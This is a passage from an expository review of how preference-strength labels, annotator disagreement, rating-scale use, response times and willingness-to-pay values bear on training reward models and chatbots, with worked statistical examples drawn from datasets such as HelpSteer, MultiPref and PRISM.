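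Afsharrad and colleagues also froze models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, then fitted cutpoints to the models' reward gaps. These models predicted 16.1%, 10.9% and 12.9% of the HelpSteer2 test ratings exactly, which is worse than the baseline of always answering 0. They conclude that cutpoints have to be learned together with the rewards. But they fitted these cutpoints to gaps on the training pairs, which the models had already seen several times and probably scored too far apart. Fitting the cutpoints to new pairs would be a fairer test.

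HelpSteer's published ratings are averages that don't show how far the annotators disagreed, so even a model that always predicted them correctly would not have measured the noise.

### Better data and the plain loss

Some of the strongest open reward models don't use strength labels in their loss. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and found that plain Bradley–Terry gave the best balance across the RewardBench categories. The alternatives were other ways to widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers, so the comparison tested loss functions more than strength labels.

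Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also used only the plain loss for the next generation, *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained eight models on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million with the help of human annotators and language models. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2% across the seven, compared with 71.6% for a 70-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had trained on HelpSteer2 with strength weights. On RewardBench, however, the NVIDIA model scored higher, with 93.9% against 90.3%.

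This comparison shows that better data can matter far more than the choice of loss, but it was not controlled. The Skywork models were trained on thousands of times more pairs, and strength labels might have improved them further.

The selection process also favored difficult pairs. When the current reward model misranked a human-checked pair, the system looked for up to eight similar pairs to label next. When the model ranked the pair correctly with 90% confidence, the system looked for one. Strength weights do the opposite by giving the clearest preferences the most influence.

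Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results on other benchmarks. All the scores in the NVIDIA comparison are in that upper range. Among reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the variants with modified losses had lower averages than the original Skywork model, even though at least one beat it on RewardBench. The researchers caution that this finding may not hold for other models.

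### Margins and learned noise scales in chatbot training

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports larger gains for chatbots. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 in several ways, then used a Skywork-V2 reward model to compare each version's answers with those of a chatbot trained by plain DPO. They also ran AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4.1 compares each chatbot's answers with a fixed set and the score adjusts for differences in length.

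| Training method | Strength labels? | Wins against plain DPO on 800 prompts (95% interval) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | No | 50% | 16.4% |
| Fixed margins | Yes | 54.75% (51.38–58.19) | 15.7% |
| Margins in noise units, learned scale | Yes | 53.31% (49.87–56.69) | 15.8% |
| Margins in reward units, learned scale | Yes | 55.81% (52.38–59.19) | 17.0% |
| SimPO | No | 58.94% (55.56–62.38) | 15.3% |
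| Length-normalised margins, constant scale | Yes | 56.56% (53.13–60.00) | 17.8% |
| Length-normalised margins, learned scale | Yes | 65.31% (62.00–68.56) | 21.6% |

Fixed margins helped a little at this size, but they lowered the AlpacaEval score. With a 1-billion-parameter model they made no clear difference, winning 50.62% of the comparisons. SimPO is an existing method that averages over the length of each answer and uses the same margin for every pair. It doesn't use strength labels, but it did better against plain DPO than fixed margins did.

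The best method combines strength margins, length normalisation and a learned scale for each prompt. Replacing the learned scale with a constant cut its win rate from 65.31% to 56.56%. In a direct comparison, the version with the learned scale won 57.69% of the time (54.31–61.00). This is the clearest gain from any of the methods, and longer answers don't explain it, because the winning chatbot wrote slightly shorter ones.

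The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs, since the main results come from a single seed. The tables also don't include a run with the learned scale but without the strength labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the labels.

These gains don't show that the network has learned which prompts produce noisy judgements. The researchers caution that the scale may reflect other things, and one of their experiments suggests that a scale can help training even when it contains almost no information about disagreement. They trained networks to predict the spread of annotators' ratings for each pair, then used the predictions as the noise scale for the 1-billion-parameter chatbot. On held-out prompts, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread. The chatbot trained with this scale still won 56% of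 its comparisons with plain DPO on 400 prompts (51.1–60.9), compared with 50.5% for fixed margins.

In an earlier version, the chatbot and the scale learned together, and the scale could range from 0.5 to 2. It settled at an average of 1.99 and hardly varied between prompts, because most of the chatbot's reward gaps were smaller than their margins.

### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would compare two models trained on the same choices, one with strength labels and one without, on how well they predict choice rates for pairs neither has seen. If 100 people each make a plain choice between the same two answers, the standard error of the choice rate is at most 5 percentage points. The comparison would show whether the labels improve the estimate of the ratio Δ/s, which benchmarks that only count correct rankings can't show.

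To test the noise scale itself, we need to see how choices respond to a known change. The chicken and dosage pairs had the same 62% choice rate, although strength ratings suggested that the dosage pair was six times as noisy. We could add the same rude closing line to the worse answer in each pair. If the line lowers that answer's reward by 1 unit, the chicken gap rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the dosage gap from 3 to 4. With noise scales of 1 and 6, people should then choose the better chicken answer 82% of the time, but the better dosage answer only 66% of the time.

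If the strength ratings were wrong and the two pairs were equally noisy, both rates would rise by the same amount. Around 200 people per pair would be enough to distinguish these outcomes, and repeating the test on many pairs would show how well strength ratings predict noise. The main difficulty is finding a change that matters equally in every pair, because people may care less about a rude remark when one of the answers could poison a child.

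## Do annotators agree on how strong a preference is?

Annotators agree moderately about which of two answers is better. It is less clear whether they agree about how much better it is, because the usual agreement score combines direction and strength, and filtering raised the scores for the released HelpSteer data. Disagreement between people also doesn't necessarily mean that each person is inconsistent, since stable differences in taste can look like noise.

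### Agreement about the winner

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) measures agreement on direction alone. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 comparisons, and two experts picked the same winner 71.4% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so researchers usually report kappa, which measures how far agreement has moved from chance towards perfection:

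κ = (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.428

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

A model trained on these labels can agree with experts more than 71.4% of the time, although the paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound. If 80% of experts prefer A, two random experts agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks A agrees with 80% of them. Agreement between two noisy people therefore understates how predictable their shared preference is. If every comparison were equally hard, 71.4% agreement would mean that about 83% of experts favoured the same side, which corresponds to a Δ/s of about 1.6.

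### One score for two questions

For graded labels, researchers use a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They square the difference between two annotators' ratings of the same pair, so on a scale from −3 to +3, ratings of −3 and +3 count as 36, while ratings of +1 and +2 count as 1. They average these squares over all pairs, divide by the average they would get if the ratings were matched at random, and subtract the result from 1.

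*Diverging Preferences* reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure uses strengths inferred from separate scores for the two answers. HelpSteer2 annotators also rated strength directly, and Wang and colleagues report 0.489 for those ratings before any filtering. Comparing answers directly may make agreement easier, but the two HelpSteer2 figures also use different scales.

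A high weighted kappa doesn't have to mean that annotators agree on strength. Imagine annotators who always pick the same winner but choose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at random. If each answer wins half the time, the average squared distance is 4/3 for ratings of the same pair and 28/3 for ratings matched at random. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, although the strength labels contain no information at all. (If −1 and +1 count as neighbours, because the scale has no 0, the figure is 0.77.)

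A better measure would be kappa for strength labels among only the annotators who picked the same winner. In this example, it would be 0. The raw scores for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are well below 0.86, so annotators in those datasets must often disagree about the winner too.

Annotators preferred opposite answers, at least one of them strongly, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. At least one annotator on each side had a significant preference in 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, so an annotator who likes detail and one who likes brevity could each rate a different answer "significantly better".

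The researchers examined disputed pairs by hand and found that differences in the preferred level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Fitting an ordered logit model to everyone's ratings would make the necklace dispute look like a very noisy comparison, because the ratings are strong in both directions, even though each annotator might give exactly the same rating every time.

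### How filtering raises agreement

Weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped pairs where these were more than two points apart. It rose to 0.878 when they also removed pairs whose average rating rounded to 0. They describe this as evidence that removing outliers improves agreement.

The same rule would make random ratings agree. Suppose three people rate each pair by clicking one of the six labels at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have a spread of two points or less. In 54 of these, all three pick the same winner, and in the other six, the ratings mix −1 and +1. The table shows weighted kappa at each stage.

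| Stage | HelpSteer2 annotators | Three random clicks per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.489 | 0 |
| After removing pairs with a wide spread | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After also removing averages of 0 | 0.878 | 0.86 |

Counting −1 and +1 as neighbours lowers the last two figures for random clicks to 0.76 and 0.77. HelpSteer2's annotators were clearly not clicking at random, because their raw kappa was well above 0. The filter also removed only 10% of their pairs, while it would remove 72% of pairs with three random clicks. This comparison slightly overstates their agreement, because some pairs had five ratings and the filter never removes those. At least three of any five ratings favour the same answer, and three ratings on the same side can't be more than two points apart.

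HelpSteer3 used the same filtering rule. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the dataset, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. Without the raw kappa, we can't tell how much each contributed. The raw kappa of 0.489 from HelpSteer2 is a better guide to agreement among trained annotators.

### The held-out annotator

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compares the choices of held-out HelpSteer3 annotators with the winner on which the remaining annotators agreed.

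| Average strength of the remaining ratings | Held-out votes | Agreed on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The filter alone guarantees both 100% figures, so they don't show that firmer preferences are more reliable. If the remaining two ratings average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3. A held-out annotator who preferred the other answer would have given −1 or lower, at least three points away, and the filter would have removed the pair. A dissenting vote can pass the filter only when all three annotators said "slightly better" and the dissenter favored the other answer.

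The published counts fit this explanation exactly. The test used 2,467 pairs, which would give 7,401 votes at three per pair. In a two-to-one split, only the dissenter's vote qualifies, so each split removes two votes from the total. With 118 dissenting votes, the total falls by 236 to the 7,165 in the table.

Three random clicks per pair would produce almost the same pattern after filtering, with 90% agreement in the lowest group and 100% in the other two. HelpSteer3's annotators agreed more often than that in the lowest group, but the test can't show whether strong ratings are more reliable than weak ones. To find out, researchers could repeat the test on MultiPref, whose individual ratings are available without such a filter.

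The paper lists other limits that would apply even to unfiltered data. The test doesn't show that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better", or that a label corresponds to a particular probability of being right. It also can't distinguish a larger reward gap from a smaller noise scale.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to measuring one person's noise. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information and one without. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings.

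| First rating | Same winner three days later |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

People who chose among the five options at random would repeat their winner 40% of the time, so both groups did better than chance. The remaining 41.4% of slight preferences may include switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. The two groups differ in the expected direction, but with so few answers the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

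The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and kept only the 291 "much better" judgements for training and testing their model. Their repeat test covers only which option won, so it doesn't show how often "much better" became "slightly better".

Other tasks give some idea of how consistently people repeat graded ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Agreement between annotators was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.373 for overall similarity. People can therefore rate consistently and still disagree with one another, which is a good reason not to treat all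 disagreement as noise. However, similarity may be easier to judge than preference.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) had less encouraging results for repeated ratings. Workers rated how positive or negative words and phrases were, and rated 180 of them twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. They changed their rating 37% of the time, and more often after longer gaps. The averages were still dependable, and one worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.9 with the mean of everyone else's. Averaging many ratings can give a good estimate of the typical opinion even if each rating is unsteady, but it hides the unsteadiness we would need to measure.

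### Ratings without a preference behind them

So far we have assumed that each person has a reward gap and reports it with some error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is sometimes false. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question changed so much over time that many seemed to have no opinion to report. Such people may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

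Ghafouri and colleagues give two examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. In the first, a user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot said hello and offered to help. One annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a non-attitude and the second a constructed preference, which a person makes up on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The neutral answer might seem balanced to an annotator one day and evasive the next time they score it.

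They classified 25 of 44 repeated ratings as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these 44 cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the result doesn't show that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. Among 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, about 20% had scores that differed by that much.

PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, includes prompts with similar meanings but different wording. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a differently worded version 0. For pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some annotators may have seen a real difference between the prompts, so these figures are weaker evidence of noise than differences between repeated ratings of the same prompt would be.

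An ordinary noise model arguably covers these cases already, since someone with no preference has a reward gap of zero and their ratings are pure noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could fit the data, but argue that the causes need different remedies. Developers should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, but they should rewrite a confusing question. Non-attitudes matter for strength labels because someone who picks one of HelpSteer's six labels at random will choose "much better" a third of the time, and NVIDIA's scaled loss counts each of those answers three times.

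The paper also argues that inconsistency shifts results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could come from the limits of the scale. Someone who rates most harmful prompts near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who rates them near 60. If an annotator only uses scores from 40 to 60, their ratings can never differ by more than 20 points, even if they rate carelessly.

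### Bold and cautious raters

Cara and Dev see the same reward gap of 1 between two answers and have the same noise scale of 1. Cara says "strongly better" when the felt difference exceeds 0.5, while Dev waits until it exceeds 2. The ordered logit model predicts these ratings:

| Rating | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly better | 62% | 27% |
| A slightly better | 11% | 46% |
| B slightly better | 9% | 22% |
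| B strongly better | 18% | 5% |

Cara and Dev both choose A 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes a cutpoint of 1 for both will estimate that Cara's noise scale and perceived gap are both 2, and that Dev's are both 0.5. Cara will look four times as noisy as Dev, although they differ only in how readily they say "strongly". Collecting more ratings would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

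The analyst can make the same mistake about a single annotator. If Cara's cutpoint rises from 0.5 to 2 over the day, the analyst will think her noise has fallen by three-quarters. This could happen if her first pairs are all similar and she later sees some terrible answers and starts to reserve "strongly" for bigger differences. Psychologists have long argued that ratings depend on the range of things a person has seen.

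Survey researchers have measured how much people differ in their use of rating scales. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked 3,358 online workers to rate things that should look the same to everyone, such as the darkness of a circle, on a slider from 0 to 100. Two numbers described each person's scale use well: a "shifter" for whether they give generally higher or lower ratings, and a "stretcher" for how much of the scale they use.

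Stretchers are a bigger problem for comparisons than shifters. A shifter on a preference scale would favour one side of the screen, and developers can cancel this out by swapping the answers. Swapping doesn't correct for the difference between Cara's and Dev's cutpoints. Stretchers are also more stable. When people took a second survey, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted, compared with about half of the variation in shifters. This suggests that bold raters tend to stay bold, although it doesn't rule out drift within a session.

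Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varied between demographic groups but much more within them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) also found that differences in scale use were mostly individual. Developers therefore can't correct for these differences using age or gender alone.

The problem also remains when language models replace people. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models' ratings of hate speech with human ratings. The models differed from people in how severely they rated and how they used the scale.

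### Fitting each annotator's scale

One remedy is to estimate separate cutpoints for each annotator, which requires a record of who gave each rating. The training data that Afsharrad and colleagues use for their ordered logit model contain a prompt, two answers and a label, but don't identify the annotator. The method also needs enough ratings from each person. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 annotators and kept three ratings for each of its 40,476 pairs, an average of only about 19 per person.

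Educational testing has a standard tool for the job, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. The log-odds of giving one rating rather than the rating just below it are

quality − rater severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for that step

Each rater has their own severity, but all raters share the same thresholds. This corrects for a strict rater who marks every summary down. It wouldn't help with Cara and Dev, because neither favours a side. A model for preference data has to let each person's thresholds move further apart or closer together.

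*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) gives each rater a slope and an offset for converting a reward model's score into that person's rating. A slope estimated from a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average, and more strongly for people with fewer ratings. For 1,394 people in PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting their scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. The method beat a single correction for everyone only when it had about five ratings per person, and did worse with about three.

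Most of the gain would disappear in comparisons, because when one person scores two answers, their offset is the same for both and cancels out of the difference. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. On MultiPref's graded comparisons, the method reduced the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. Raj attributes the mismatch to the formula's assumption that ratings are continuous and vary along a bell curve, which isn't true of ordered labels.

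A person's slope depends on both how they use the scale and how much they agree with the average annotator about what makes a good answer. Someone who disagrees will have a low slope, because the reward model's scores predict their ratings poorly. Raj found that differences in values accounted for most of the variation in slopes in PRISM.

Even if we knew each annotator's cutpoints exactly, we could compare the noise only across Cara's own comparisons, not between her comparisons and Dev's, because their units of reward may differ.

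### Common reference items

Another remedy is to have everyone rate the same reference items, as with anchoring vignettes. Critics doubt that everyone reads vignettes the same way, because respondents may fill in missing details from their own lives or sympathize with some characters more than others. Benjamin and colleagues therefore added visual questions like the circles, which leave respondents less to fill in.

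Visual questions correct for only part of the variation in how people use the scale. About three-fifths of that variation was common to all topics, and the rest was specific to what people were rating. For example, Cara might use the scale boldly for chatbot answers but cautiously for circles. Questions about pairs of chatbot answers would match the task better, but annotators may genuinely disagree about how large the difference between two answers is. Benjamin and colleagues describe the same trade-off for questions about life satisfaction.

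The correction did work in a case that could be checked. People rated their own height on the 0–100 slider and also reported it in ordinary units. Adjusting for how each person used the scale strengthened the relationship between the two answers, as it did for weight and several other quantities. A developer could run a similar check with pairs that differ in something countable, such as the number of arithmetic mistakes.

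Differences in how people use the scale can also depend on where an item falls on it. Many demographic groups gave similar average ratings to reference questions with an overall average near 70, but their averages diverged for questions near 55. Reference pairs should therefore include small, medium and large differences. A few pairs won't be enough to correct each person's ratings reliably. Benjamin and colleagues found that individual corrections were biased and noisy with a realistic number of reference questions, so they estimated averages and variances for the whole sample instead.

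HelpSteer3's annotators came from two companies. The published scores had a standard deviation of 2.04 for general questions, which one company handled, and 1.70 for multilingual questions, which the other handled. If both groups had also rated a few hundred of the same English pairs, we could tell whether the first group used stronger labels or saw answers that differed more.

### Comparing two preferences

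Chittepu and colleagues avoid labels by asking which of two preferences is stronger. They base the idea on MACBETH, a decision-making method from the 1990s in which people compare differences in attractiveness. They also cite research on best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst items from a small set instead of rating each one. In the 2017 study of sentiment, this was more reliable than rating scales. Comparing preferences could plausibly be more reliable too, but the experiments don't test this because language models supplied all the annotations.

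In the main experiment, a chatbot trained on randomly chosen comparisons of preferences beat one trained by plain DPO 62.4% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 61.3% when the language models' score differences were used directly as margins. Reducing exact differences to "stronger" and "weaker" therefore did not lower the win rate.

In a smaller experiment with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger. The resulting chatbot won 62.2% of its comparisons, while the one trained with score margins won 56.9%. But its implied reward gaps correlated no better with the original score differences than those from the scaled loss did (rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.17). The method seems useful for training chatbots, but these results are weak evidence that it measures preference strength more accurately.

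Asking human annotators the question could show which of two comparisons is noisier without any assumption about cutpoints. People choose the better answer 62% of the time for both the chicken pair and the dosage pair. If they consistently say that their preference between the dosages is stronger, the dosage pair has the larger gap, so it must also be noisier to have the same choice rate. Their reports would only rank the two pairs, so they wouldn't show that the noise is six times as large.

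The wording would have to make clear that "stronger" means a bigger difference in quality. An annotator who instead reports how sure they feel should find the two preferences about equal, because Δ/s is the same for both pairs. Annotators also have to read two questions and four answers each time, so a developer might ask this only about pairs whose choice rates are already well known.

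## Can response times or money values supply the missing scale?

In principle, response times and money values can each supply part of the missing scale. When people decide within a few seconds, their average decision time helps show whether their mistakes come from a weak preference or from haste. Money values express reward gaps in dollars, and combining them with choices would allow the noise to be measured in dollars too. In practice, response times did not help when researchers trained a reward model on chatbot comparisons, and the main study of money values used hypothetical payments.

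### Weak preferences and hasty decisions

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model. A person comparing A with B gathers evidence, which starts at zero and moves up and down at random while drifting towards the better option at an average rate of v per second. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches the barrier at +a first, and B if it reaches the barrier at −a first. The drift rate v is larger when the preference is stronger, and a is larger when the person is more cautious and waits for more evidence.

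The version in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets v equal to the reward gap Δ. It also sets the standard deviation of the random movement over one second to 1. The probability of choosing A is then

σ(2av)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale s of 1/(2a), so cautious people make less noisy choices. Choices alone reveal only the product av. Decision times add a second equation. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

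mean choice / mean decision time = v/a

Suppose Eva has a drift v of 0.5 and barriers at a distance a of 2, while Finn has a drift of 1 and barriers at a distance of 1. The product av is 1 for both, so both choose A 88% of the time and have a mean choice of 0.76. But Eva takes 3.05 seconds on average and Finn takes 0.76 seconds, so v/a is 0.25 for Eva and 1 for Finn. Multiplying av by v/a gives v², which puts Eva's drift at 0.5 and Finn's at 1. Finn sees a gap twice as large as Eva does, and his choices are twice as noisy because he decides on less evidence.

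Strength ratings could distinguish Eva from Finn only if both used the labels the same way. Decision times don't depend on what anyone means by "strongly", and a computer can record them without an extra question.

### One unit is still a convention

Multiplying the drift, the barriers and the random movement by ten doesn't change the choices or the response times. Setting the random movement to 1 is therefore only a convention when modelling one person answering one kind of question, but it is an assumption that could be wrong when comparing people or questions. If the random movement in Eva's evidence has a standard deviation of 2, her answers imply a drift of 1 and barriers at a distance of 4. Her reward gap and noise scale are then the same as Finn's.

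The assumption is especially doubtful when people lack knowledge. Annotators choose the better answer 62% of the time for both the chicken pair and the dosage pair. Suppose they spend four times as long on the dosage pair because they keep trying to remember the right dose. The product av is the same for both pairs, but v/a is a quarter as large for the dosage pair, so its estimated gap is half that of the chicken pair. Its true gap is six times that of the chicken pair. Because the random movement is fixed at 1, the model can account for extra noise only as haste, so it estimates the gap wrongly when people think for a long time and still don't know.

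Researchers can check one part of the model, its prediction that mistakes on any given pair take as long on average as correct choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) notes that mistakes are often faster when a task is difficult. An extended model allows for this by letting the evidence start at a random point.

### Reading time

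A recorded response time also includes time spent reading or looking at the options. Suppose Eva and Finn each need one second for this, and a researcher counts it as decision time. Their estimated gaps are then 0.43 and 0.66 instead of 0.5 and 1, so Finn's is only 1.5 times Eva's. If reading takes 30 seconds, as it easily might for two chatbot answers, the estimates are 0.152 and 0.157, and the difference almost disappears.

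A researcher who knew the exact reading time could subtract it from the response time. But reading time varies with the length and difficulty of the text, and an error of a few seconds in estimating it would be as large as the decision times.

### Snacks, gambles and delayed payments

The 2024 study examined a learner that must find a person's favourite option using a limited amount of that person's time. The researchers used three existing datasets, in which 42 people chose between food gambles, 31 compared 17 snacks with a reference snack, and 39 chose between pairs of snacks. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's data and used it to simulate that person's answers to the learner's questions.

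The fitted barriers suggest that people differ considerably in noise. For the food gambles, the barrier distance ranged from 0.72 to 2.47. If the random movement is the same for everyone, those distances correspond to noise scales from 0.70 down to 0.20.

Using decision times as well as choices consistently helped the learner find the favourite. It made little difference whether the learner was given how much of each response time was decision time, but the non-decision time averaged less than 0.8 seconds in all three datasets. The answers were simulated with the same model the learner used, so the study doesn't show how much real response times would help.

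The study's formulas imply that decision times help most when preferences are strong. With a known barrier distance of 1 and a drift of 1, a choice and its decision time together carry 1.8 times as much information about the gap as the choice alone. With a drift of 3, they carry about 34 times as much, because the person picks the same option 99.8% of the time and another choice alone adds almost no information.

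Echenique and colleagues extend the approach to data in which each pair appears only once. Their loss for one comparison is

(t/2) × g² − z × g

where t is the response time, z is +1 for A and −1 for B, and g is the model's estimate of v/a for that pair. If someone chooses A three times and B once, taking 8 seconds in total, the loss is smallest when g is 2/8, or 0.25. The losses add up across different pairs, so a model can learn from pairs with similar features instead of repeated questions.

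A test of the method used real response times from an experiment in which people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. After training on 100 of a person's choices and the response times for them, the model predicted another 40 choices with an average error rate of 6%. A model trained on choices alone predicted less accurately and made people look less patient.

Echenique and colleagues also report that 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. Such a high share probably means the predicted spread was too wide, because that range would hold only 68% of the times if they followed a bell curve and 86% if they followed an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed.

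### Ranking times within one annotator

*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes the weaker assumption that a quicker answer means a stronger preference only among similar comparisons by the same annotator. Comparing times between annotators can be misleading. Suppose Eva has a drift of 1 and barriers at a distance of 2, while Finn has a drift of 0.5 and barriers at a distance of 0.5. Eva takes 1.9 seconds on average and Finn takes 0.24, although his preference is half as strong.

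The method sorts each group of comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to make that order likely. For two comparisons with gaps of 2 and 1, the order with the larger gap first has a probability of 49%, and the reverse order has 22%. A group with only one comparison gives the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The method uses only the order of the times, so it can improve the relative sizes of the gaps but doesn't estimate anyone's noise or caution.

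The method improved on plain Bradley–Terry in simulations with 50 training comparisons and annotators who answered at different speeds. When a drift-diffusion model generated the answers, the correlation between the sizes of the learned and true gaps rose from 0.50 to 0.56. In another simulation, where response times tracked the gaps more closely, it rose from 0.53 to 0.68.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, ranking the comparisons in several ways. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on two versions of RewardBench.

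| What determined the ranking | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking (plain Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| Chance | 47.7% | 76.3% |
| Response time | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% | 80.0% |

Response times did no better than a random order. One likely reason is that MultiPref's timer kept running while annotators rated strength, answered other questions and justified their choices. For a typical annotator, response time correlated at 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with how much the four annotators agreed. When the researchers ranked all annotators' times together, accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs was worse than with a random order, perhaps because careless annotators answered quickly and their poor answers counted as strong preferences.

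Stated strength scored 6 points higher than response time on RewardBench 2, but its 0.6-point lead over plain Bradley–Terry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). The method also couldn't make full use of the labels because "slight" preferences outnumbered "clear" ones, which left a third of the comparisons without a partner that had a different label.

Agreement raised the score by 3 points and matched plain Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer comparisons, but it requires four annotations per pair, while the other methods use one. The agreement score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, so it includes the strength ratings of all four annotators. Apart from those ratings, agreement is a choice rate, which reflects Δ/s and not Δ.

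### Which improvements matter most?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need to know how strong a preference is because training a chatbot involves trade-offs between prompts. They tracked 100 prompts during DPO training and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell.

Suppose chatbot A corrects a dangerous medical error, while chatbot B slightly improves the style of two other answers. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is much better overall.

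Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best chatbot using only comparisons of which answer to each prompt is better. In their proof, two people agree about the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more, so one prefers chatbot A overall and the other prefers B. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm must select the same chatbot for both, and that choice is wrong for one of them.

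The proof assumes that people never choose inconsistently. If choices are noisy and the noise scale is constant, choice rates do reveal the relative sizes of the gaps. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets contain only one choice per pair, and that a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice can both produce a choice rate near 100%. Their reply is convincing for the many pairs where one answer is obviously better.

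### What would you pay for the better answer?

Their solution is to ask for willingness to pay, the most an annotator would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five dollars is five times one dollar, whereas "much better" isn't necessarily three times "slightly better". The training loss is

(Δ − w)²

where w is the stated price, so the model learns reward gaps in the unit of the prices.

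Unlike strength labels, prices have an outside unit, so they could also measure noise. Suppose people would pay $0.50 on average for the better chicken answer and $3 for the better dosage answer, counting a price as negative when someone prefers the worse answer. Since Δ/s is 0.5 for both pairs, the noise scale is $1 for the chicken pair and $6 for the dosage pair. The spread of the prices gives a second estimate of the noise scale. If a person's noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, repeated prices for the same pair should have a standard deviation of about 1.8 times that scale.

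Whitfill and Slocum used prices to improve training, not to measure noise, and only one person priced each pair in their training data. The five labelers they hired priced more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The labelers said adding a price took roughly 6–10% longer than making a plain choice.

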